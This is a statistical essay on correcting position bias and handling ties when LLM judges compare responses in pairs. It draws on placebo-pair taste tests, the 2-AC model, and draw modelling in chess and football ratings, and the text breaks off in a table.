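Two signs can help to show where a judge falls between fully shared and independent errors. If the error is fully shared and b is the same for every pair, all inconsistent verdicts favour the same slot. In *PRIMEAPE*, 4.2% of comparisons favoured the second slot both times, so at least one of these conditions fails there. Independent errors would give ν = 2cosh(b), which is never below 2, so a fitted ν below 2 in swap-and-draw labels rules out independence.

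The overall rate of inconsistency is less informative, but it limits what chance can explain. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that judgments were inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The 57.9% in the worked example is well within this range.

Without an order effect, independent verdicts would disagree on at most half of the pairs, or two-thirds if the judge could also declare ties. The rates for Gemini and Qwen could in principle come from chance alone, but the rate for Llama could not. If Llama always named a winner and had the same order effect on every pair, one of the two positions must have multiplied a response's odds of winning by at least six.

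### Swap-and-discard exaggerates the gap

Swap-and-discard keeps a comparison only when the verdicts from both orders agree. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds among the remaining comparisons are e^(2v), so a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 2v, twice the true gap. In the example, it gives 2.0 instead of 1.

This happens even without an order effect. A judge with b = 0 that prefers i with odds of 3 to 1 will pick i in both orders nine times as often as it picks j in both. Two verdicts that agree are stronger evidence than one, but the rule records them as a single verdict.

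Doubling every gap preserves the ranking and the relative distances between items. An analyst who knew that the verdicts were independent could halve the estimates. The rule discards a larger share of the verdicts on close pairs than on lopsided ones, but under independence this only makes the estimates less precise, because the remaining verdicts on a close pair still have odds of e^(2v).

If the error is shared, the consistent verdicts have odds of 0.405 to 0.084, and the estimated gap is 1.57. Halving it would give 0.78, which is too small. With c halfway between its extremes, the estimate is 1.75. Swap-and-discard therefore exaggerates the gap at any degree of positive dependence, but the right correction depends on that degree, which can't be estimated from the surviving labels.

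### Half-wins and averages shrink it

For a judge that never declares a tie, swap-and-average gives the same scores as swap-and-draw with ties counted as half-wins. The expected score for response i is

m(v) = ½[σ(v + b) + σ(v − b)]

The mean of two verdicts does not depend on how they are related, so this formula holds whether the verdicts are independent, share an error or fall anywhere in between. The formula also gives the expected result of a single verdict in random order. In the example, m is 0.660, which a Bradley-Terry fit converts to a gap of 0.664, about a third less than the true value.

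When the responses are close in quality, this attenuation multiplies v by about 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). At v = 0 the expected score is ½, and it rises with v at a rate of σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), because the logistic function has the same slope at b and −b. Near a probability of ½, log-odds change four times as fast as the probability, so the log-odds of the averaged score rise at four times that rate.

Let D be the probability of picking the first slot minus the probability of picking the second when the responses are equally good. Then D = σ(b) − σ(−b) = tanh(b/2), so σ(b) = (1 + D)/2. Substituting this gives a rate of (1 + D)(1 − D), or 1 − D². Without an order effect, the rate would be 1.

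This is the attenuation factor that Liu and colleagues derive. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time has D = 0.1, and small gaps shrink by only 1%. At 80%, which corresponds to b = ln 4, D is 0.6 and the loss is 36%. At 90%, the loss is 64%. Averaging cancels the direction of the order effect, so two equal responses end up at exactly ½. But the verdicts of a judge that mostly follows position contain little information about quality, and averaging can't recover what is missing.

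The attenuation is proportionally weaker for larger gaps. Multiplying out m(v) gives odds of (e^v + cosh(b)) to (e^(−v) + cosh(b)). With b = ln 4, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 shrink to 0.66, 1.44 and 3.28. As the gap grows, the amount lost levels off at ln cosh(b), or 0.75 here.

Because the shrinkage isn't proportional, the gaps no longer add up. If i is better than j by 1, and j is better than k by 1, the averaged scores imply gaps of 0.66 for each step and 1.44 for the full distance, instead of 1.33. *DIAL* proves that, apart from special cases, no set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce the averaged probabilities for three items all compared with each other. The misfit can be small, and over a limited range of gaps averaging acts almost like a change of scale. Averaging also never reverses a preference, because the averaged score is above ½ exactly when v is above zero.

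The change of scale matters because each judge has its own D, so the change differs between judges. When several judges compare the same systems, one that strongly favours a slot will appear to respond weakly to quality. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in real judges. An analyst who gives less weight to judges with low estimated sensitivity could be penalising them for position bias alone.

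The shrinkage is worse when the order is unbalanced. Liu and colleagues calculate that when b = 1 and the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons, a fit without an order term gives 0.528 times the true gaps. With balanced orders the factor would be about 0.8. The larger error is guaranteed to disappear only if the order is balanced for each judge and each comparison; having each system come first half the time overall isn't enough.

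The attenuation comes from fitting averaged scores with a plain Bradley-Terry model. It is easy to undo if b is known, because the average of two independent verdicts keeps all their information about v. For a pair with an expected score of 0.660 and b = ln 4, solving m(v) = 0.660 gives v = 1. In training, the same correction replaces σ(r_i − r_j) in the loss with ½[σ(r_i − r_j + b) + σ(r_i − r_j − b)].

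Graded verdicts also mix preference for a response with preference for a slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes five grades from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the response in the first slot. If q is the preference for one response over the other and s is the preference for the first slot, the score should be q + s when that response is first and −q + s when it is second. Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result gives q, and half their sum gives s.

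This works as long as both scores fall within the scale. With q = 2 and s = 1, the scores should be 3 and −1, but the judge can't score above 2, so it gives 2 and −1. The calculation then gives q = 1.5 and s = 0.5. *The Format is the Filter* warns of distortion near the ends of the scale and notes that the method treats the steps between grades as equal.

### The half-point in Elo ratings

Counting a tie as half a win is exactly right in one case, which is implicit in Arpad Elo's chess rating system. After each game, the system adds K(s − σ(v)) to a player's rating, where v is the rating gap on the log-odds scale, K sets the size of the step and s is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The system does not specify the probability of a draw.

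Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, asked what model of draws would justify the half-point. They squared the identity σ(v) + σ(−v) = 1, which gives three terms that also sum to one:

P(win) = σ(v)²

P(draw) = 2σ(v)σ(−v)

P(loss) = σ(−v)²

Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the draw probability is the average of the log probabilities of a win and a loss. A draw therefore changes the rating by the average of the changes for a win and a loss, which is what scoring it as ½ does. The expected score is also correct, because σ(v)² plus half of 2σ(v)σ(−v) equals σ(v).

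These are the swap-and-draw probabilities for independent verdicts with b = 0. They form a Davidson model with a gap of 2v and ν = 2, which Szczecinski and Djebbi also note, using a different scale. Edwards interpreted this case as two hidden comparisons, and with an AI judge those comparisons are the two queries.

For an AI judge with no order effect and independent verdicts, counting ties as half-wins is therefore the maximum-likelihood method and recovers v exactly. An order effect raises ν above 2, so the judge produces more ties than this method allows for, and the method treats the extra ties as evidence that the responses are closely matched.

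Sport has the opposite problem. Elo's implicit model predicts that equal players draw half their games, but Szczecinski and Djebbi observe that draws are rarer than this wherever chess and football federations use the ratings. In *FIFA ranking*, Szczecinski and Roatis (2022) put ν at about 0.8 for international football. A convention that suits one source of ties may therefore not suit another.

### Fitting a model for ties after the swap

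An analyst who has only swap-and-draw labels could also fit a tie model. Whether this works depends on how the errors are related. The table shows the gap each method recovers from a large number of verdicts when v = 1 and b = ln 4. In the two rows for tie models, the analyst fits the tie parameter to this one pair.

| Method | Independent verdicts | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|
| Swap-and-discard | 2.00 | 1.57 |
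| Ties as half-wins, or swap-and-average | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Davidson model on swap-and-draw labels | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| Rao-Kupper model on swap-and-draw labels | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Bradley-Terry model with an order term | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the verdicts are independent, Davidson's model gives 2v, so the analyst must halve it. If the error is shared, the Rao-Kupper model gives the right answer directly. Only the order term gives the right answer in both cases, because it uses the proportion of wins in each display order, which are 0.916 and 0.405 however the two verdicts are related. To fit it, the analyst needs the original verdicts with their display orders, which swap-and-draw labels no longer contain.

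If the verdicts share an error, a formula that treats them as independent will understate the margin of error for the estimated quality gap.

Allowing the judge to declare ties complicates these results but preserves their main features. Suppose the judge follows Davidson's model with ν = 1, the order effect is added to the quality gap, and the two verdicts are independent. Consistent wins still outnumber consistent losses by e^(2v) to 1. With v = 1 and b = ln 4, however, swap-and-draw now records ties on 78% of pairs. The judge declared a tie in both orders on only 7% of pairs, named different winners on 30%, and named a winner once and declared a tie once on 40%. The labels no longer follow Davidson's model exactly, because the weight of the pairs with one winner and one declared tie grows with the quality gap.

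### Biases that move with the response

Even a perfect correction for order recovers only the judge's own preference. A judge that favors long answers favors them in either slot, so swapping the order doesn't remove this bias, and it becomes part of v. Consistent verdicts on every pair therefore don't show that the judge is right.

Adding a length term to the model doesn't solve this the way adding b solves the order problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Suppose each response has its own unrestricted strength, and the model adds c to the log-odds of elaborate responses. Raising the strength of every elaborate response and lowering c by the same amount leaves all predictions unchanged, so more comparisons can't determine c. Position doesn't have this problem because the same response can appear in either slot.

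Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one plain and one elaborate, and it chose the elaborate answer every time. To correct for this, they write the same content at two levels of elaboration, so that length varies while content stays fixed, just as swapping varies position while the answers stay fixed.

### Two orders or twice as many pairs

Judging a pair in both orders takes two queries. With the same number of queries, a developer could judge twice as many pairs once each and fit b. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging the two orders removes the bias towards one slot, but that the second query may be better used on another pair.

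Suppose the budget is 10,000 queries, and the aim is to estimate the gap between two systems with v = 1 and b = ln 4. Using 10,000 different pairs, half in each order, gives a standard error of 0.029 for the estimated gap. Using 5,000 pairs in both orders gives the same standard error if the two verdicts on each pair are independent. If the two verdicts share an error, the standard error rises to 0.032, and matching the first design would take about 21% more queries.

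Swapping is most wasteful when there is no order effect to correct. If b = 0 and both verdicts share the same error, the second verdict always repeats the first, so half of the verdicts add no information.

These figures leave out another advantage of judging each pair in only one order. The same number of judgments covers twice as many pairs, so a reward network has twice as many examples from which to learn to score responses that no judge has seen. The loss also needs little change. It is −log σ(r_first − r_second + b) if the first response wins and −log σ(r_second − r_first − b) if the second wins.

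Single-order verdicts on unconnected pairs can't determine b without some restriction on the strengths. One restriction is that random order makes positive and negative gaps equally common, so a judge with no order effect should choose each slot half the time. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) applies this idea to judges that report probabilities. It multiplies the odds for the first response by a single constant, chosen so that the judge picks each slot equally often. If b is the same for every pair, this constant is e^(−b).

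Liusie and colleagues use a shortcut for the Bradley-Terry model that estimates b as the log-odds of the judge's average probability for the first slot. They describe it as an approximation, and it tends to give too small a value because averaging probabilities before taking log-odds pulls the result towards zero. The same effect attenuates quality gaps. If half the gaps are 1 and half are −1, and b is ln 4, or 1.39, the average probability is 0.756 and the shortcut gives 1.13.

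Swapping only some of the pairs is safer. If 1,000 pairs like those in the example appear in both orders, and the verdicts are independent, the ratio of "first slot both times" to "second slot both times" gives b with a standard error of about 0.09. This uses 2,000 of the 10,000 queries. The other 8,000 can go to new pairs, which makes 9,000 pairs in total, compared with 5,000 if every pair were swapped.

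Balancing the orders exactly may not help much. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score one response at a time, and varied the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores. With ten queries per response, random and perfectly balanced orders gave almost the same correlation with human ratings, and about three queries gave most of the benefit. A fixed order did clearly worse only for strongly biased judges. These results concern the order of score options, so they are only indirect evidence about swapping responses.

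Swapping every pair is useful because b may not be constant. Suppose b is ln 2 for short responses and ln 8 for long ones, and the fitted value is ln 4. The corrected log-odds for every single-order verdict are then off by 0.69, in a direction that depends on the length and on which response came first. If a pair is judged in both orders, averaging the two log-odds removes b whatever its value, but this requires a judge that reports probabilities or enough repeated queries to estimate them.

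The simpler rules differ in how much a varying b distorts their estimates. Under independence, swap-and-discard gives 2v for both kinds of pair, because b does not affect the ratio of consistent wins to losses. With a shared error and v = 1, it gives 1.31 for the short responses and 1.75 for the long ones. Half-wins give 0.90 and 0.43. Under half-wins, two pairs with the same difference in quality would therefore appear to differ by a factor of two, only because the judge relies more on position when the responses are long.

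The swapped pairs can also show whether this is happening. If verdicts are independent, the ratio that gives b doesn't depend on quality, so a developer can calculate it separately for short and long responses, or for different kinds of task, even if the quality gaps differ between the groups. If the ratios are similar, judging each pair in a single order and fitting one b makes better use of the budget. If the ratios differ between identifiable groups, each group can have its own b. Swapping every pair is worth the extra verdicts when b varies in ways that no such grouping captures.

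## Taste tests with identical samples

When a judge compares two different items, the verdict depends on the quality gap, the order effect and the judge's readiness to declare a tie. If the judge unknowingly compares two copies of the same item, the quality gap is zero, so any preference must come from chance, position or how the question is asked.

Sensory scientists have often asked consumers which of two identical samples, called a placebo pair, they prefer. They usually allow "no preference" as an answer, but most tasters report a preference anyway. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave placebo pairs to more than 2,000 consumers. In the main trials, consumers tasted potato chips and answered in writing. About 30% reported no preference, and about 70% reported preferring one of the identical samples. Moving the "no preference" option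 to the first, second or third place on the answer sheet made no significant difference.

Tasters report preferences between two samples from the same batch of chips. Such samples can differ a little, so sensory scientists call them "putatively identical". These differences can't be the main explanation for the preferences, because tasters also report preferences between identical samples of juice, which is far more uniform.

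### The 2-AC model

The two-alternative choice (2-AC) model explains how an honest taster can prefer one of two identical samples. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012) point out in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* that the model applies equally to difference tests and preference tests.

The model assumes that the same product tastes slightly different each time. Each tasting produces a perception drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages for the two products. The taster compares one perception of A with one of B. The difference between them has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two perceptions add up. As in the Rao-Kupper model, the taster states a preference only if the difference exceeds a threshold, here called τ, in either direction. Writing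 Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the three probabilities are

P(A preferred) = Φ((d′ − τ)/√2)

P(B preferred) = Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2)

P(no preference) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

With d′ = 1 and τ = 0.5, 64% of tasters prefer A, 14% prefer B and 22% report no preference.

For an identical pair, d′ = 0 and the probability of "no preference" is 2Φ(τ/√2) − 1. If 20% of tasters give this answer, then Φ(τ/√2) = 0.6, so τ/√2 = 0.253 and τ = 0.36. Two perceptions of the same product differ by 1.13 on average, about three times this threshold. A taster who reports every perceived difference above 0.36 will state a preference on four out of five identical pairs.

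When the products differ, the three proportions determine both d′ and τ. Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), in the *R-companion* to their earlier paper, work through a test with ten tasters, of whom two prefer B, two have no preference and six prefer A. The share that prefers B is 0.2, and the share that prefers B or has no preference is 0.4. The standard normal quantiles for these shares are −0.842 and −0.253, and multiplying them by √2 gives −1.190 and −0.358. τ is half the distance between these two results, 0.416, and d′ is their midpoint with the sign reversed, 0.774. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from −0.27 to 1.86, so ten tasters are too few to rule out that people like the products equally.

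The 2-AC model is also a form of the cumulative probit model, a standard regression model for ordered answers. Analysts can therefore fit it with general statistical software and add terms for the taster, the serving order or anything else that might shift the answers.

### How the question changes the threshold

The rate of "no preference" answers depends heavily on who is answering and what the answer sheet looks like, even though the name "threshold" suggests a limit of perception.

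In *Biases in paired preference tests* (2019), Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues gave 96 American and 192 Japanese consumers six pairs of grapefruit juice, three of which contained identical samples. On the identical pairs, the Americans reported no preference 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. Jeon and colleagues also found a lower rate among Korean consumers than among Americans. When they offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the rate rose to as much as about 60%.

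The table converts these rates into the parameters of the three tie models, assuming no order effect.

| Identical pairs | No preference | τ (2-AC) | α (Rao-Kupper) | ν (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, Japanese tasters | 9% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Juice, American tasters | 24% | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Several "no preference" options | up to about 60% | 1.19 | 1.39 | 3.00 |

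Adding answer options roughly doubled τ, though it can't have made the tasters less sensitive. The parameter must therefore largely describe how much of a difference people want to perceive before they commit to an answer. Analysts have little reason to expect the same value when the form of the question changes, and the same probably applies to AI judges whose prompts describe the tie option differently.

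Deriving preferences from separate ratings also changes the tie rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, tested potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies with a direct preference question that included a "no preference" option, a nine-point liking scale, and a six-point scale that combined liking with intention to buy. On the two scales, a consumer who gave both samples the same rating counted as having no preference.

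Most consumers reported false preferences for the identical pairs. The rating scales produced somewhat fewer than the direct question, and the six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the six-point scale having fewer categories, not to its wording. If a person's ratings of the same cookie were spread evenly over the scale, two ratings would match one time in nine on the nine-point scale and one time in six on the six-point scale. Real ratings cluster, so they match more often, but a scale with fewer categories still produces more ties. The same must hold for an AI judge that scores each response separately.

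Kim and colleagues treat preferences on the placebo pair as a measure of "hidden demand characteristics", the cues in a test that lead people to think a certain kind of answer is expected. Someone who has agreed to a preference test may feel obliged to have a preference. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues, 2014) also describes some consumers as responding to the testing situation instead of the product.

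The 2-AC model doesn't need this explanation, because random variation in perception can produce any rate of false preferences. The two accounts are compatible, since a wish to be helpful would lower τ. But one of Jeon and colleagues' results doesn't fit well with the idea that people mainly want to please the experimenter. With two "no preference" options, the only Korean group that gave significantly fewer "no preference" answers than the Americans was the one that answered anonymously.

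People also get tired, and the taste of one sample lingers into the next. Language models have neither problem and, unlike tasters, can detect that two texts match word for word. The experimental method therefore carries over to other judges more safely than the tie rates do. The fact that people declare ties on 20% or 30% of identical pairs doesn't mean an AI judge should.

### Measuring an order effect with nothing to prefer

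Researchers can estimate both the order effect and the threshold from an identical pair, because the quality gap is known to be zero and the answers provide two independent proportions. Suppose 45% of tasters prefer the sample they taste first, 30% prefer the second and 25% have no preference. In the 2-AC model, the same calculation as for the ten tasters gives τ = 0.46 and an advantage of 0.28 for the first sample. In Davidson's model with an order term b added, the odds of 45 to 30 give b = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and ν = 0.68.

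Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear advantage for the first juice and no clear tendency to pick the sample with the higher code number. They suggest that their experimental approach may be the reason, and they still recommend balancing the order because other researchers have found such effects. Jeon and colleagues adjusted for the balance of serving orders before using answers on identical pairs to analyse other tests.

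### The identicality norm

An ordinary preference test checks whether the people who chose a product split 50/50. If they do, they may have opposite tastes, or most of them may be unable to tell the products apart and be choosing at random. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, makes this point in discussing a 55/45 result.

Opposite tastes can be common even when the average consumer prefers one product. Christensen and colleagues fitted the 2-AC model to repeated tests of two yoghurts and let each consumer have a different d′. An average consumer had a d′ of 0.94 or 0.37 in favour of yoghurt A, depending on which yoghurt served as the reference. The standard deviation of d′ between consumers was 1.65, so many preferred yoghurt B.

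Asking each person more than once helps separate the explanations. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) examined ways to do this in one session, including four comparisons of the same two products. But a person who can't tell the products apart and has to choose still has a 1/8 chance of picking the same one all four times.

*Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) describes another approach, which Daniel and John Ennis proposed in 2012. For each product category, researchers first measure how often people report a preference between identical samples, a rate Ennis and Ennis called the identicality norm. The researchers then compare the answers for two different products with this norm instead of with an even split.

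Suppose the norm for a product is 40% for one sample, 20% for no preference and 40% for the other. Some earlier research reported this split, although Jeon and colleagues did not always find it. Now 200 people compare two different recipes: 90 prefer A, 90 prefer B and 20 have no preference. The 50/50 test detects no difference between the votes for A and B. But under the norm the expected counts are 80, 80 and 40, so half as many people as expected had no preference. A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Here it gives 12.5, with a p-value of 0.002. People can apparently tell the recipes apart and disagree about which is better.

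This calculation treats the norm as exactly known. Christensen and colleagues showed that the test proposed by Ennis and Ennis finds too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the norm in the example came from only 50 tasters, a chi-squared test that allows for the norm's uncertainty gives a statistic of 3.8 instead of 12.5, and the p-value rises to 0.15.

If the two recipes were identical, a test that treated a norm estimated from 50 tasters as exact would report a difference about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With a norm estimated from 2,000 tasters, the rate would fall to about 7%. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests in simulations and found two that kept the error rate under control at typical sample sizes and were good at detecting real differences.

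An identicality norm should be easier to measure for an AI judge than for tasters, since each extra comparison takes only one query. The measurement would still require many different responses, because thousands of repeated queries about the same few texts would give a precise answer for those texts only.

### Giving each taster both kinds of pair

A norm taken from other people may not suit the people in a particular test. Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007), in *Be your own placebo*, introduced a double test in which each consumer judges both a real pair and a pair of identical samples. The extra pair requires more tasting, and Kim and colleagues found that the order of the two pairs occasionally influenced the answers through slight contrast effects.

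Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fit the 2-AC model to pairs of identical samples and pairs of different products together. They use the identical pairs to estimate how readily consumers state a preference, and the other pairs to estimate how far apart the products are. Their method works whether the same people judge both kinds of pair or different people judge each.

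Some researchers instead exclude everyone who reports a preference between the identical samples. According to *Paired preference tests* (2011), this greatly reduces the number of participants, although fewer are excluded if the answer options are about buying rather than liking.

The 2-AC model suggests that the filter removes many tasters for little benefit. If all tasters share a threshold of 0.36, chance alone will eliminate 80% of them, and the remaining 20% will be no more reliable than the others. If thresholds differ, the filter mostly keeps people with high thresholds, who will also report more ties on the real pair. Unlike swap-and-discard, the filter selects people by their answers to a different comparison, so with a shared threshold and independent errors it wastes data but doesn't exaggerate the quality gap.

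Zhang, Halim and colleagues (2016), in *Paired Preference Tests*, avoided the problem by asking people how strong each preference was. They compared the distribution of strengths for a pair of different potato chips with the distribution for identical pairs, separately for the people who preferred each kind of chip. This gives a d′ value for each group, and they report that false preferences on the identical pairs do not distort these values.

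### What people mean by "no preference"

A person may report no preference because the samples seem the same, or because they taste different but equally good. The 2-AC model uses one threshold for both cases.

Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, tried to separate them. Ninety consumers compared classic with lightly salted chips, and a fruit drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. The comparisons used three formats: a pair of different samples followed by a pair of identical ones, a set of three samples with two identical, and a new "tetradic" test with four samples. In the three- and four-sample formats, people who reported no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart.

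Fewer than 30% of participants chose "no preference" in any format, and those who did included both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't. A person can therefore find two samples equally good even when the difference is obvious, so a norm based on identical samples may not predict the tie rate for two products, or two responses, that differ but are equally good.

Lam and colleagues also found that consumers whose answers agreed within one format often gave a different answer in another. People with stable tastes can be this inconsistent. With d′ = 1 and τ = 0.5, where 64% of answers favour the better product, two independent answers match only 48% of the time. On average, the consumers slightly preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in every format, though the preference was statistically significant only for the drinks in the paired test and the chips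 in the three-sample test. Lam and colleagues concluded that results should be aggregated when differences are small.

### Odesky's claim and the sharing out of ties

Market researchers often want a single figure for each product's support, so they have to decide how to count people who report no preference. Odesky claimed that if these people were forced to choose, they would split in the same proportions as everyone else. For example, if 60% of the people with a preference chose A, then 60% of the others would also choose A when forced.

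If the choice axiom behind Davidson's model holds for people's choices, removing the "no preference" option should leave the ratio of A to B choices unchanged. Angulo and O'Mahony tested this prediction with consumers and found that the ratio changed.

The 2-AC model gives a reason to expect this. A taster who would have reported no preference, but has to choose, would naturally pick whichever sample seemed slightly better. With d′ = 1 and τ = 0.5, 82% of tasters who state a preference choose A. Only 56% of those who report no preference would choose A if forced, because their perceived differences are close to zero. In a test without the "no preference" option, A would get 76% of the votes. Dividing the ties in proportion to the stated preferences gives A 82%, and splitting them evenly gives it 75%.

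Dividing ties between the two samples also affects how strong the evidence looks. The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham compared three common ways of handling "no preference" answers: splitting them evenly, splitting them in proportion to the other votes, and leaving them out. Suppose 48 people prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 have no preference. The z-statistic below measures how far the votes depart from an even split, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

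| Treatment of the 20 "no preference" answers | A | B | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 48 | 32 | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| Split evenly | 58 | 42 | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Split in proportion | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 0.046 |

Only the proportional split makes the preference significant, because it adds 20 votes that nobody cast. Baumgardner and Tatham call this practice "especially dangerous" because it can easily suggest a difference where none exists. They also dislike the even split, which makes a test less sensitive and assigns people answers they didn't give. They prefer to treat "no preference" as a third outcome, which for a significance test is almost the same as leaving the ties out.

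For a reward model, the size of the gap matters as well as its statistical significance. Dropping the ties or splitting them in proportion gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a learned reward difference of 0.41. Splitting them evenly gives 0.32. The 2-AC model fitted to the same answers predicts that A would get 58.3% of the votes in a forced choice, a difference of 0.33. If the threshold account is right, splitting ties evenly is a better approximation here than dropping them, at least for estimating what the same judge would choose without a tie option.

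The failure of Odesky's claim removes the main justification for assuming that people who report no preference resemble everyone else. It does not by itself prove the threshold account, since forced choices could depart from the proportional split in other ways. An analyst can test the same assumption on an AI judge by querying it again on the pairs it declared tied, in both orders, without the tie option.

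## Draws in chess, football and chatbot votes

Records of real contests contain thousands of results between competitors of very different strength, so they show how ties and order effects change as competitors become stronger or less evenly matched. Identical pairs can't show this because their quality gap is always zero. Analysts can use the records to check two assumptions behind the standard models: that a draw is equally good evidence of closeness whoever is playing, and that the order effect b is the same for every pair.

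### Chess: more draws between stronger players

Glickman tested both assumptions on chess games. The first set consisted of master games from international events between 1995 and 2007, published in *Chess Informant*. Glickman used only the 19,453 games in which the players' ratings differed by at most 200 points. About 174 rating points equal one unit of log-odds, so the largest rating gap in this sample is v = 1.15.

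Glickman modelled the log-odds of a draw as the sum of two smooth curves, one for the difference between the players' ratings and one for their average. For a given rating difference, draws became more common as the average rose, especially among higher-rated players. Two grandmasters can therefore draw more often than two club players who are just as evenly matched.

Glickman also applied the same method to the 11,802 games that had a winner. White's chances seemed to rise slightly at the highest ratings, but Glickman describes this result as less conclusive.

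These patterns led Glickman to let both the tie parameter ν and the order effect b in David's model depend on s, the average strength of the two players:

ν = e^(β₀ + β₁s)

b = (α₀ + α₁s)/2

The weights for a win, a loss and a draw keep the same form as before. Two extra parameters let the model change with the players' strength. As strength rises, β₁ makes draws more or less common, and α₁ makes White's advantage larger or smaller. If both are zero, the model reduces to David's.

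Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. Players in these events typically play nine games, each against a different opponent. Glickman used each player's pre-tournament rating as the starting estimate of their strength, and set a rating of 1500 as zero on the strength scale.

The estimate of β₁ was 0.120 (95% interval 0.103 to 0.138), and the estimate of α₁ was 0.037 (0.000 to 0.074). The table shows what these estimates imply for two evenly matched players. Its draw rates leave out White's advantage, which hardly affects them.

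| Rating of both players | ν | Draw rate | b for White | White's odds of a win over a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| 1847 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.24 |
| 2195 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.29 |

(Glickman gives a draw rate of 0.489 for the second row, but that calculation raises the weight of a draw with the players' strength and leaves the weights of a win and a loss unchanged.)

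The two sets of games are reasonably consistent. About 39% of the *Chess Informant* games were draws. The US Open model, when extrapolated, predicts that rate for two players rated about 2560, which is grandmaster level.

Glickman also compared versions of the model using the deviance information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. The full model scored 43,821 and David's scored 44,658. Fixing β₁ at zero gave 44,553, and fixing α₁ at zero gave 44,086. Glickman treats a difference of two or three points as meaningful, so the 265-point increase from fixing α₁ seems at first sight to be strong support for a growing White advantage.

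But a version with no White advantage scored 43,956, better than the version with a constant advantage. This is hard to believe, because the constant version includes the other as a special case and should lose at most a couple of points for its extra parameter. The full model also puts White's advantage nearly ten standard errors from zero. The scores therefore seem to contain errors of a hundred points or more, and the interval for α₁, which touches zero, is a better guide than these scores. The evidence for strength-dependent draws is much firmer, because the interval for β₁ is far from zero and the international games show the same pattern.

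Letting ν vary with rating has a modest effect on estimated gaps. A player who takes two-thirds of the points against an opponent, counting draws as half, is ahead by v = 0.91 if the two players' average rating is 1500 and by 1.05 if it is 2195. Using one ν for everybody would make both gaps wrong by around 7%.

The reason stronger players draw more is less clear. Glickman suggests that they make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans. Players can also agree to a draw, and the US Open pairs players with similar scores, so two strong players tend to meet in the later rounds, when half a point may be enough for a prize. Only the first explanation has an obvious counterpart for an AI judge, which might find it harder to separate two excellent responses than two poor ones.

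Testing this on preference labels would be difficult. Chess players meet many opponents, so all of them can be placed on one scale. A training set, however, may contain only two responses to each prompt, and the usual loss depends on the gap between their scores, not their average. Estimating β₁ would therefore require an outside measure of the two responses' quality, such as separate ratings.

### Football: what fitting the draw rate gains

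Elo's half-point for a draw implies that equal competitors draw half their games. In the English Premier League, the rate was about 25% over ten seasons. Szczecinski and Djebbi therefore proposed κ-Elo, in which κ is Davidson's tie parameter ν and the user sets it to suit the sport. After each match, a team's rating changes by K(s − F(v)), where s is 1, ½ or 0 as in ordinary Elo and F is the expected score in Davidson's model:

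F(v) = (e^(v/2) + ν/2) / (e^(v/2) + e^(−v/2) + ν)

If v = 1 and ν = 0.7, the stronger team should average 0.68 points per match, whereas ordinary Elo expects 0.73.

If p is the share of matches that end in a draw, a quick estimate of ν is 2p/(1 − p). A draw rate of 25% gives 0.67, which Szczecinski and Djebbi round to 0.7. The estimate is a little too low, because the formula treats every match as even, and uneven matches produce fewer draws.

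Szczecinski and Djebbi ran the algorithms on each season separately. They used the first half to let the ratings settle and the second half, 190 matches, to test predictions. They measured accuracy with the log score, the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), where lower is better. Giving each of the three results a probability of one-third would score 1.10.

Elo's implicit draw model, in which ν = 2, produced particularly poor predictions. Szczecinski and Djebbi therefore also tested a hybrid that rated the teams with ordinary Elo but predicted results with ν = 1. The table shows the average scores over the ten seasons from 2009–10 to 2018–19.

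| Method | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Probabilities from the bookmaker Bet365 | 0.95 |
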